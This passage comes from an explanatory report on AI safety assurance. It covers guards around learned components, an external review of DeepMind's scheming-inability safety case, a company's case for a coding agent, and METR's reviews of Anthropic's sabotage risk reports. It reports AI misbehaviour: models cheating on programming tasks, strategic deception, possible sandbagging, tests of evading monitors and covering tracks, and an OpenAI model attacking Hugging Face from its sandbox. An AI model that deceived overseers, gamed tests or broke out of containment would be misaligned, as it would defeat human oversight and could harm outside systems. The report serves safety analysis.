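For changes that are hard to control, they suggest repeating earlier tests to check for worse performance, and releasing the update in stages. A staged release limits how many people are exposed while the developers find out whether the new version is safe, but it does not show that the version is safe. For changes that come too often for the approval process, they suggest agreeing in advance how far each parameter may move and monitoring the system continuously. This looks workable for the speed at which a vehicle brakes, but much less so for a neural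 network, whose millions of parameters have no individual meaning that an engineer could set limits on.

### Guards around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers rely too much on making the learned component itself trustworthy. Their 2024 report describes a "dependability perspective", in which engineers should place critical trust only in components whose behaviour they understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted and check them from outside while the system runs (*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, 2025).

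The 2021 templates show what such guards could look like:

- An environment guard detects conditions that the component was not trained for. A simple light sensor, for example, can tell that it is too dark for the drone to fly.
- A health guard makes small changes to an image and sees whether the component's answer changes. If it often does, the answer is not reliable.
- A behaviour guard enforces limits on what the system does, such as a lower maximum speed in bad weather.

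When a guard detects a problem, conventional software slows the vehicle, stops it or sends it back. Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the guards so that engineers could verify them by traditional methods.

The benefit can be large. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* deals with systems that have two channels. In the version that matters here, one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail. If the doubts about the two are unrelated, then

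$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{complex channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel has a fault})$$

Suppose the learned component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the guard has a relevant fault. The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 demands without a failure. This bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty guard always fails when the learned component does.

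The July workshop listed ways that guards themselves can go wrong. A guard may respond too slowly. It may perform poorly in the same situations as the sensor it is checking, or rely on the same satellite signal. An oversensitive guard can be dangerous, for example if it makes a vehicle brake suddenly in traffic. An attacker could also trigger a guard deliberately to disable the system.

The strongest reply to the dependability view is that a guard often has to perceive its surroundings. A guard meant to stop a car from hitting pedestrians must locate them, and engineers have no good way to do that without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the difficulty themselves in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. A self-driving car plans its actions using a model of its surroundings built by a learned perception system, and from the dependability perspective nobody can assure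 that the model is accurate. A guard that uses the same model has the same errors, and giving the guard its own learned perception adds another component that nobody can fully assure.

A learned guard almost certainly has some faults, so the second factor in the formula goes from 1% to nearly 100% and the guarantee disappears. The team has to estimate how often both components fail together. If the guard misses 1 obstacle in 100, independently of the main component, the joint failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. If the guard also fails in half of the cases where the main component does, the rate is 1 in 2,000.

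Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may need machine learning, but ask that it differ from the component it checks. In their 2024 report, they treat their own approach and the effort to make learned components trustworthy as two ends of a range, and say that many systems need some of both.

The strength of the reply depends on the guard's task. A speed limiter doesn't need to recognise anything. Conventional software can also check some answers that only a learned component could find. For example, a short program can confirm that a delivery schedule produced by machine learning gives no driver two jobs at once. A radar-based guard can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, although it may then brake for harmless objects. The reply's strength also depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down and a drone can usually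 land, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

A guard seldom removes the need to argue about the learned component, but it can make the argument much easier. A team that must show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for a camera system alone has little hope of doing so. With a good conventional guard, the team may need to show only 1 in 1,000, which 4,603 well-chosen tests could support.

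### What the standards ask for

Software standards differ in how much explicit argument they require. DO-178C, which covers software in commercial aircraft, consists largely of objectives that developers must meet, with 71 for the most critical software. Several concern the quality of requirements, and one is that each low-level requirement can be verified. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that reasoning like their belief network may lie behind such objectives. If so, DO-178C addresses the doubt about the oracle before testing starts, without requiring anyone to record it.

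An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim. The annex is guidance, not a requirement, and a team that reads only the number of demands can easily miss the assumptions behind that number.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues grouped it with newer standards that set high-level goals and expect a structured safety case, but don't prescribe how developers must show they have met those goals. This gives a team more freedom than DO-178C does, but the result also depends more on how hard someone challenges the argument.

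Section 16 of UL 4600 deals with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold in use. Suppose a case relies on the claim that a car's object detector disagrees with its other sensors no more than twice per mile. The operator can measure this rate across the fleet every day. If it rises to five per mile, the claim is false, and the operator has a sustained defeater before anyone has been hurt. Like the re-evaluation triggers on a defeater card, though, the indicators cover only doubts that somebody has already thought of.

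## An outside review of an AI developer's safety case

A large language model is a learned component that can write code, run other programs and argue with the people who check its work. A simple guard like a speed limiter covers little of what such a model might do, so some developers base their safety case on the model's own abilities instead. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, including defeaters they had found themselves.

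*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how a team of six outsiders then spent three months looking for flaws in the argument.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro supposedly could not scheme

An AI system is misaligned if it has aims that its developer did not intend, and it schemes if it pursues them covertly. It is hard to show that a model has no such aims, so Phuong and colleagues argue instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to do severe harm, whatever its aims.

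Two abilities matter in the argument. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about one's own position, such as which settings limit one's actions. Let *H* stand for "the model can cause severe harm", *S* for "it has top human-level stealth" and *A* for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then

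$$H \Rightarrow S \land A, \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

Severe harm requires both abilities, and the model lacks at least one, so it cannot cause severe harm. This conclusion is true if both premises are true.

Phuong and colleagues support the first premise by comparing AI to human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to succeed. For situational awareness, they cite expert consensus.

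The second premise depends on 16 tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, describes several of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one test of situational awareness, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at a time. The model can complete its task only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

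| Ability | Tests | Solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 5 | 2 | About 44% success at steering a person's decision and 35% at exploiting a pattern in the oversight, both similar to human results |
| Situational awareness | 11 | 2 | 42% success at switching on a disabled tool, and none on eight of the tests |

The model had 50 attempts at each test of situational awareness. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 50 about 60% of the time, but would succeed about ten times in 1,000 real opportunities. Fifty failures therefore show that success is uncommon, but don't rule it out.

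Phuong and colleagues themselves raised the related doubt that AI agents may get more opportunities to cause harm than people do and so need less stealth. They also noted that a model might work too fast for its overseers, or have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that nobody can follow. Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers must check large volumes of AI-written code, and a developer may have economic reasons to keep it weak.

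The other defeaters concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specific to predict behaviour elsewhere. Few people took the stealth tests for comparison, so the human scores are noisy. The testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

Phuong and colleagues called these defeaters important but judged that the safety case would hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within about four months.

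### How the six reviewers worked

Each reviewer gave the project about one day a week, which came to roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They adopted the attitude that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson recommends, which is to try to show that the system is unsafe. The work went roughly like this:

1. They studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each person read the case alone and wrote down initial doubts.
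3. They checked its scope: what decision it supported, what it claimed, about which system, in which surroundings and for how long.
4. They drew a model of the system, because the case did not include one.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and developed four of them.
6. Two people each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work and listed the defeaters.
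7. Others weighed the test results, read the cited literature and looked for counter-examples.
8. The team built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Reviewers had already raised many of the later findings as doubts when they read the safety case individually, and the most experienced reviewers spotted the most. This is good evidence for having several people read alone, but it makes it harder to tell how much the following weeks of structured analysis added.

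At the end, the team returned to its first list and found several points it had not developed. One was that the case treats each ability as present or absent, although a model might have it in part. Another was that Phuong and colleagues present an argument about inability but rely on human oversight, which belongs to an argument about control. Any review team could compare its first and last lists with little effort.

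### What the case left undefined

The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of the argument is about scheming, but the claim as worded also covers honest mistakes and misuse. Phuong clarified the intended meaning before the review began, and Barrett and colleagues understood that the wording was deliberately broad because oversight was supposed to prevent severe harm whatever its cause.

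The case also did not define "severe harm". In another 2025 paper, Google DeepMind described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold they could check, so they used New York legislation and British government guidance to set one: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

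The term "internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean a few research teams at Google DeepMind, or all of Google, which has 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome and Search. A safety case needs much stronger evidence for a model that can change code used by billions of people than for one that summarises papers for 50 researchers.

The reviewers' system model has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who set tasks and approve results. By their account, the tests cover only one of these, the language model. In use, the other components could give the language model some of the abilities it lacks. For example, a prompt might contain network details that the model could not have worked out, and a memory store might let it collect such details over many sessions.

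In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant broad access, and the assistant submits a change to the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automatic checks, and a human reviewer approves it. Under ordinary load, it causes a chain of failures, and payment processors, airlines and hospitals lose their systems. This scenario requires no scheming. Stealth and situational awareness would help the assistant cause the failures, but neither is necessary.

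This scenario defeats the top claim as worded, but not the narrower claim that the model could not cause such harm by scheming. Google DeepMind's later report on Gemini 3 Pro uses narrower wording, stating that models need both abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

### Ten old defeaters and ten new ones

The reviewers' published list has 20 defeaters. They mark ten as ones that Google DeepMind had already noted. These are the other ten:

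| Part of the argument | New defeater | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The wording covers far more than scheming | Narrow it, or argue for the rest |
| Harm requires both abilities | Stealth may be enough if the prompt supplies the facts | Show that the model lacks both |
| Harm requires both abilities | Situational awareness may be enough if the model talks staff into relaxing oversight | Show that the model lacks both |
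| Harm requires both abilities | The software around the model can supply part of each | Justify the thresholds again for the full system |
| Harm requires situational awareness | Leaked passwords or broad access can replace it | None given |
| Harm requires situational awareness | Experts have not agreed on the level required | None given |
| Oversight stops people from causing severe harm | Nobody has shown how well it works | Test reviewers and monitors in realistic attacks |
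| The model lacks stealth | The tests mostly leave out the surrounding software | Test the full system, or narrow the claim |
| The model lacks situational awareness | The tests are narrow and miss what builds up over several sessions | Broaden the tests |
| The model lacks situational awareness | The pass mark is arbitrary | None given |

The last one is not entirely new, since Phuong and colleagues had already called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The others reveal gaps in the developer's analysis, as none of its own ten defeaters challenges the scope of the top claim or the need for situational awareness.

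Showing that the model lacks both abilities would improve the safety case, but it would not cover the coding assistant scenario, which requires neither ability. To address that scenario, the developer would need to narrow the claim or tighten access controls.

Another weakness is that the "or" in the second premise provides less redundancy than it appears to. The argument survives if the model has only one of the two abilities, but Phuong and colleagues list sandbagging and poor elicitation as defeaters for both sets of tests. Suppose each set has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the chance that both sets are misleading would be only 4%. But if there is a 10% chance that sandbagging or poor elicitation spoiled all the tests, the chance that the argument loses both supports is at least 10%. The cargo aircraft had the same problem when one lightning strike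 could disable three channels.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model that deliberately fails one must already have realised that it is being tested, and so has the ability the test is supposed to detect.

### Could an ordinary employee do severe harm?

The case labels its support for the claim about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees, so they looked for counter-examples.

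On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change without trying to hide it, and the usual checks did not stop it.

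Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it was not severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a better example because its worldwide cost was almost certainly above the threshold. The reviewers put the British losses at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the news article they cite gives only an upper estimate, "up to £2.3bn".

Both incidents were accidents, but they are relevant to a case about deliberate sabotage because if an honest mistake can get through review, so can a deliberate change that looks like one. Making one such change also takes much less stealth than running a secret campaign for a year. The accidents refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, but they do not show that causing it is easy. Companies make huge numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so a saboteur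 would still have to know which change to make.

The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. This example fits the claim best because the trader acted deliberately and the loss was well over the threshold. He needed to conceal his trades, but it is unclear whether his stealth was "top human-level", which the case does not define precisely.

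The support for situational awareness was also weak, but for a different reason. One of the two papers cited for the consensus, by Ngo and colleagues, argues that situational awareness makes deception possible. It also discusses failures that do not require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. The safety case uses only the first point.

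### How much the tests support

The reviewers assessed the results using the reasoning behind Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures. They thought numbers would be too subjective, so they used five verbal grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
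| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the tests of situational awareness | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The support is moderate for claims about what happened in the tests and mostly weak for claims about what the model could do in use. The safety case would not have held if Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed all 16 tests, so its failures do provide some support, even where that support is weak.

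The 16 test results are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count those eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon, even if it understands its position well.

The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor does not flag it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. It solved two of the other three tests, which is slight evidence against the claim that it lacks stealth.

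The reviewers found that the exercise helped them think but wrote that its results were "not directly useful". A team with less time could probably skip the grades and ask which tests differ from each other.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case organizes defeaters into an argument for a conclusion of its own. This shows which defeaters belong together and how much they matter in combination, which a list of 20 does not. The three counter-cases in the review are arguments that the safety case has not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model will cause it.

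The first attacks the reliance on tests, with six lines of argument:

- The model may have been sandbagging.
- The tests of situational awareness are too narrow.
- The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests.
- Testing from the outside cannot show the very low failure rates that critical systems require.
- A model may be aware of something and not act on it.
- Nobody has argued that tests alone are enough.

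The reviewers join these six objections with "or", so any one is sufficient if it is strong enough. But the six overlap, much as the eleven tests do. The first and fifth both concern a model that could pass but does not. In the fourth and sixth, the reviewers argue that tests are not enough, which would defeat any language model safety case that relies on testing, however good the tests. This may well be correct, but it gives Google DeepMind little help in improving this case. The objection about narrow tests is more useful because the developer can act on it soon.

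The second counter-case is about oversight. Its first objection is that the safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly reviewers can intervene or who can switch the model off. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do. People tire of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Finally, if AI helps to write the monitors that will later watch AI, the oversight is not fully independent.

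The third is the least specific to AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators never rely on product testing alone, and also examine how a company works. A developer may update its model after the tests, as in the reactor example. Errors in the test software may go unnoticed, and there may be nobody with the authority to stop a launch when commercial pressure builds. The safety case mentions economic pressure as a defeater but describes no arrangement to resist it.

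### Accepted, or left undecided?

Phuong and colleagues found and published ten defeaters, which they called important, but concluded that the safety case would hold for now. Barrett and colleagues assume that the developer regarded these defeaters as acceptable residual risks, but object that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

These doubts look more undecided than accepted. They are specific, and the four-month limit is at least an informal expiry date. But the paper makes one overall judgement about all ten and gives no reasons for accepting any particular one. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether Google DeepMind thinks weak oversight of AI-written code is unlikely, harmless or someone else's responsibility.

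A written acceptance of that doubt might have read as follows (the details are invented). The model may propose changes to internal research code but not to Android or Chrome. In a trial, reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted faults. A missed fault could waste weeks of work but could not reach the public, and the head of research accepts this risk until the next model arrives. Writing the acceptance down lets others dispute every line of it.

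It is a little unfair to ask Google DeepMind for "quantification" here, because nobody has good figures for risks like these, as Barrett et al. (2025) found for new kinds of cyberattack. But reasons do not have to be numerical. The invented example, for instance, relies mainly on a limit to the model's access.

A stronger defence is that researchers writing a paper cannot accept a risk on Google's behalf, and perhaps never meant to. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews safety cases before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these levels, so the policy would not have required a safety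 case for it.

Google DeepMind also used the research paper's conclusion in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind answered that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to make this dangerous, so it was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm". Google DeepMind also repeated that there are no explicit criteria for accepting this kind of risk.

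That is difficult to defend, because if the argument is strong enough to set aside a finding of deception, its defeaters need a decision too. Google DeepMind also based the launch on its tests of whether models can automate AI research, which it considers a more mature approach to misalignment than the inability argument. Even so, the doubts about human oversight were no closer to being resolved in November than in May, and by then a product depended on the answer.

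Google DeepMind did examine one defeater, the possibility of sandbagging, by checking Gemini 3 Pro with automated tools and reading transcripts. It found several places where the model recognised that its environment was artificial, and one where the model considered sandbagging and decided against it, but no actual case of sandbagging. These checks partly resolve the doubt for Gemini 3 Pro but not for the earlier model, and they work only to the extent that the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

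The tests also changed. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five stealth tests. The dropped test appears to be the one on steering people's decisions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had done about as well as people. The difference between the two stealth scores is therefore weak evidence of whether stealth has declined.

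### How far to trust the review

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond Phuong's clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. Some of what they call missing, such as a hazard log or a description of the oversight, may exist inside the company. The reviewers acknowledge this, and say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for these documents before continuing.

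Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, which suggests a more formal role for these tests. Google DeepMind dates that version to 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date, so it cannot be a response to the published text.

Another outside review involved more contact with the developer. An AI company had accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect its rewards during training, and it shared its account of the problem with the research organisation Redwood Research before publishing it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the company discussed the issues in detail and changed its text to address the most important criticisms. A reviewer who works this closely with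 a company learns more but may also find it harder to be blunt.

The standard is open to question too. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case had supported the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they listed 14 purposes it might have had, from guiding a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They then judged it as a deployment document. A missing hazard log is a serious fault in a deployment document but normal in a research paper. The criticisms of the reasoning apply to both, because nine of eleven tests measuring the same thing would weaken a research paper too. Once a case is public, other people may also rely on it for decisions it was not written to support.

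The reviewers also favour the method they used, which Bloomfield helped to create. Some of their findings are breaches of its conventions, such as attaching evidence directly to a claim or joining subclaims with "or". Phuong and colleagues could reasonably reply that they never promised to follow those conventions. The review does not compare the method with another, and the early success of the individual reading suggests that six experienced people might have found many of the same problems without any method. For example, someone who has worked in a large company could have raised the defeater about leaked passwords.

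Time is the most practical limit. The safety case was supposed to hold for about four months, but the review appeared almost a year after it, when Gemini 3 Pro had already been out for months. Four person-months is a small effort for a company of Google's size, but a review this late can improve only the next safety case.

### Telling a real analysis from a token one

A reviewer with a list of defeaters in front of them can look for these signs:

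| Sign of a real analysis | Sign of a token one | Google DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Each defeater challenges a particular claim | A general paragraph on "limitations" | Real |
| Some defeaters threaten the top claim and its main assumptions | Every defeater concerns a detail | Mixed: five question the effect of oversight, none the scope |
| The team changed a claim, a test or a control because of a defeater | The argument is the same before and after | Mixed: no change in the case itself, some in the later report |
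| Each open defeater has reasons, a responsible person and an expiry date | One sentence accepts them all | Close to token |
| The authors state what would make them withdraw the claim | No result could count against it | Mixed: passing the tests would, but nothing similar exists for oversight |
| Later documents carry the doubts along with the conclusion | The conclusion travels alone | Close to token |
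| Outsiders find little that is both new and serious | Outsiders find a gap in the first week | Mixed: ten more defeaters, some of them serious |

The third sign is the hardest to fake. A team can add names, dates and estimates to a register in an afternoon, but a narrower claim or a new access control leaves traces in other documents and usually requires someone to give something up. If all of a team's defeaters turn out to be false, it may have nothing to change, but it should then be able to show the results of its investigations.

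By these signs, Google DeepMind did the first half of a real analysis. It searched seriously for defeaters and published what it found, but stopped before reaching a decision. If a company published a conclusion without any defeaters, most of the last column would be empty, and a reviewer should treat that as worse than a mixed column.

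## Deciding about AI systems while defeaters stay open

Most companies that use an AI model did not build it. They have to decide whether it is safe for their purposes even if the developer's own safety case has open defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such a decision for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories. The chief executive wants the engineers to produce software faster with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and submits code on its own. The agent runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-maker.

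The team first considered reusing Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not fit because Google DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The threshold for severe harm, which the outside reviewers had put at $1 billion, was also a hundred times the loss that RobotCorp would tolerate. Barrett and colleagues therefore want AI developers to give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which it holds. Suppliers of car and railway components already do this.

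### Dividing up one chance in 10,000

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team counts harm over the whole life of the robots, so a fault that the agent writes this month counts even if it injures someone in five years.

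The team then divided this allowance between three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Allowance | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the agent maliciously | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent makes a mistake | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent schemes | 1 in 40,000 | The team in the trial |

The three allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, provided every possible harm belongs in exactly one row. If a harm has several causes, the team files it under its main cause. One defeater in the case is that nobody has tried this rule on mixed cases, such as when an employee and an agent each do half the damage.

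Three quarters of the allowance therefore depends on safety cases that nobody has written. The last quarter, 1 in 40,000, has to cover two routes to harm. A scheming agent could hurt people through the robots' code, or it could act directly on the company's own systems, for example by diverting money to pay for computing power. The team has not yet split the quarter between these routes, but it already claims all of it for the code, which leaves nothing for the other route. An even split would give each route 1 in 80,000, and the argument about the code would have to be twice as strong.

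### Five of the 18 defeaters

The team's register has 18 defeaters. These five give an idea of the range:

| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight that works on people may not work on an AI, which is faster and produces more | Superseded by new controls | Low |
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| The code checks may all fail for the same reason | Open, acknowledged | High |
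| Nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 | Open | Moderate |
| Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | Open | High, and more evidence cannot settle it |

The first is the only one of the 18 that the team resolved completely. RobotCorp had inherited the assumption about oversight from Google DeepMind. The team withdrew it because nobody could measure it, so no result could have shown it to be wrong. In its place, the team specified checks that should work even if the agent writes better code than any human reviewer. Every change must correspond to an approved requirement and go through several analysis tools. Another check covers the agent's whole history, since an agent could spread an attack over five harmless-looking changes. Two people review anything that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation.

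These checks partly answer the second defeater. Code cannot enter a product until it has passed them, so a fast agent has to wait. The doubt remains for problems found later. RobotCorp can then suspend the agent and remove its work from every unfinished version, but it would need an audit and perhaps a recall to deal with robots that customers already have.

Eleven of the 18 defeaters concern the argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, which the team also took from Google DeepMind and plans to delete. Deleting it is sensible because it gave the case little support, but this would also shrink the register to seven entries, six of them unresolved, without making the robots any safer.

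The register was also incomplete. When the team compared its case with British government guidance on human insiders, it found that it had not considered an AI that influences employees or one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

### From deployment to funding more work

The chief executive originally wanted to use the agent throughout the company. The defeaters in Google DeepMind's case made that impossible to justify, so the team limited the agent to product developers. The team then added the code checks and the robots' physical limits, which software cannot override. The resulting argument could work, but almost every item of evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered".

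The team therefore changed the question so that the head of product development now has to decide whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence, and the decision about deployment comes later. A bad deployment decision could kill someone, while a bad funding decision wastes money and the company can reverse it.

Barrett and colleagues did not assess the residual risk because they considered the case too immature. It lacks an essential figure, the share of harmful changes that the code checks catch.

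Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in three months, and the robot's physical limits fail to prevent harm in 1 case out of 100. To stay within the allowance for scheming, the code checks may miss no more than 1 harmful change in 400:

$$\frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant about 1,200 harmful changes, and the checks would have to catch them all. If the agent makes ten attempts instead of one, the number rises to about 12,000. RobotCorp has not planted any yet. The multiplication is also valid only if the checks and the physical limits fail independently.

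The funding decision also needs evidence, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the cost of the controls with the benefit of faster programming. The head of product development should ask which defeaters the money could close. Planted changes can test the code checks, but the team judges that no amount of evidence will settle how the agent might change employees' behaviour. RobotCorp should find out whether that doubt alone would prevent deployment before it pays to address the others.

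The trial design also included a check on the decision-maker, who writes down which parts of the case they do not understand and whether the decision depends on each one. An expert might also plant an error in the safety case to see whether the decision-maker finds it. The team did not run these tests, so nobody knows yet whether a busy executive would pass them.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

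Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on what it calls sabotage risk, the possibility that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic presented the first, in 2025, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. It published two reviews at the same time, one by an internal team and one by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible".

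In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, the same rating. A reader cannot tell from the identical wording whether the risk had grown.

The reasons behind the rating are more informative. Anthropic considers eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or interfering with decisions in major governments. For each one it lists the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers these doubts, among others:

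| Doubt about Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's answer | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| It may recognise tests and behave well in them | Many test scenarios are new each time | It can probably still tell that they are artificial |
| It may be more capable than Anthropic thinks | In a survey, none of 16 employees thought it could soon replace a junior researcher | Five of them had first said otherwise |
| It may reason in ways that monitors cannot read | Results in mathematics, where this should help most, were reassuring | It would probably help more with cheating or scheming |
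| Its training may have rewarded seeking power | An AI scanned the training tasks for such rewards | The scan failed for 4% of tasks, but people checked that these looked no worse |

The survey was also the main evidence for a rating of the model's research ability. According to the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a model, three of the five employees had called such a replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. They changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR does not know how much pressure they felt, but either way it does not think a small survey would reliably detect dangerous new abilities.

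METR agreed with the overall rating but was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. The model had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of METR's long programming tasks, and METR suspected that the tests had missed other misbehaviour. Three of the eight arguments about sabotage rely on those tests, so a weakness in them affects all three.

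Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was good at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than the result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors.

Under Assurance 2.0, a conclusion is unsupported if any claim it needs is uncertain. METR used its own judgement instead, and part of its confidence came from outside the argument. It says it would have been less sure if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for several weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence about what the model can do, but much weaker evidence about poisoned training data, which might do no harm until someone trains a later model on it. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying gave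 similar false reassurance about its safety.

Anthropic revised its report after reading the first draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. But in May 2026, METR again questioned survey evidence, this time from a broader Anthropic risk report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR added that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automates all of it. By then Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

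METR can criticise Anthropic's argument, but only Anthropic can accept the remaining risk. METR's March 2026 review does not name anyone at the company who accepted it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication, a right METR wants to end in future. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, which gave some protection against a veto because they would have noticed if no review had appeared.

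### The Hugging Face incident

Developers test a model's dangerous abilities in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They argue that this is safe because the model can't reach anyone outside. An obvious defeater is that the sandbox may have a gap and the model may find it.

This happened to OpenAI in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that one of OpenAI's models, while trying to complete a task, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident confirmed the doubt about OpenAI's sandbox. It also makes the same doubt about another company's sandbox credible enough that the company has to answer it, though it does not prove that the sandbox will fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable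 models.

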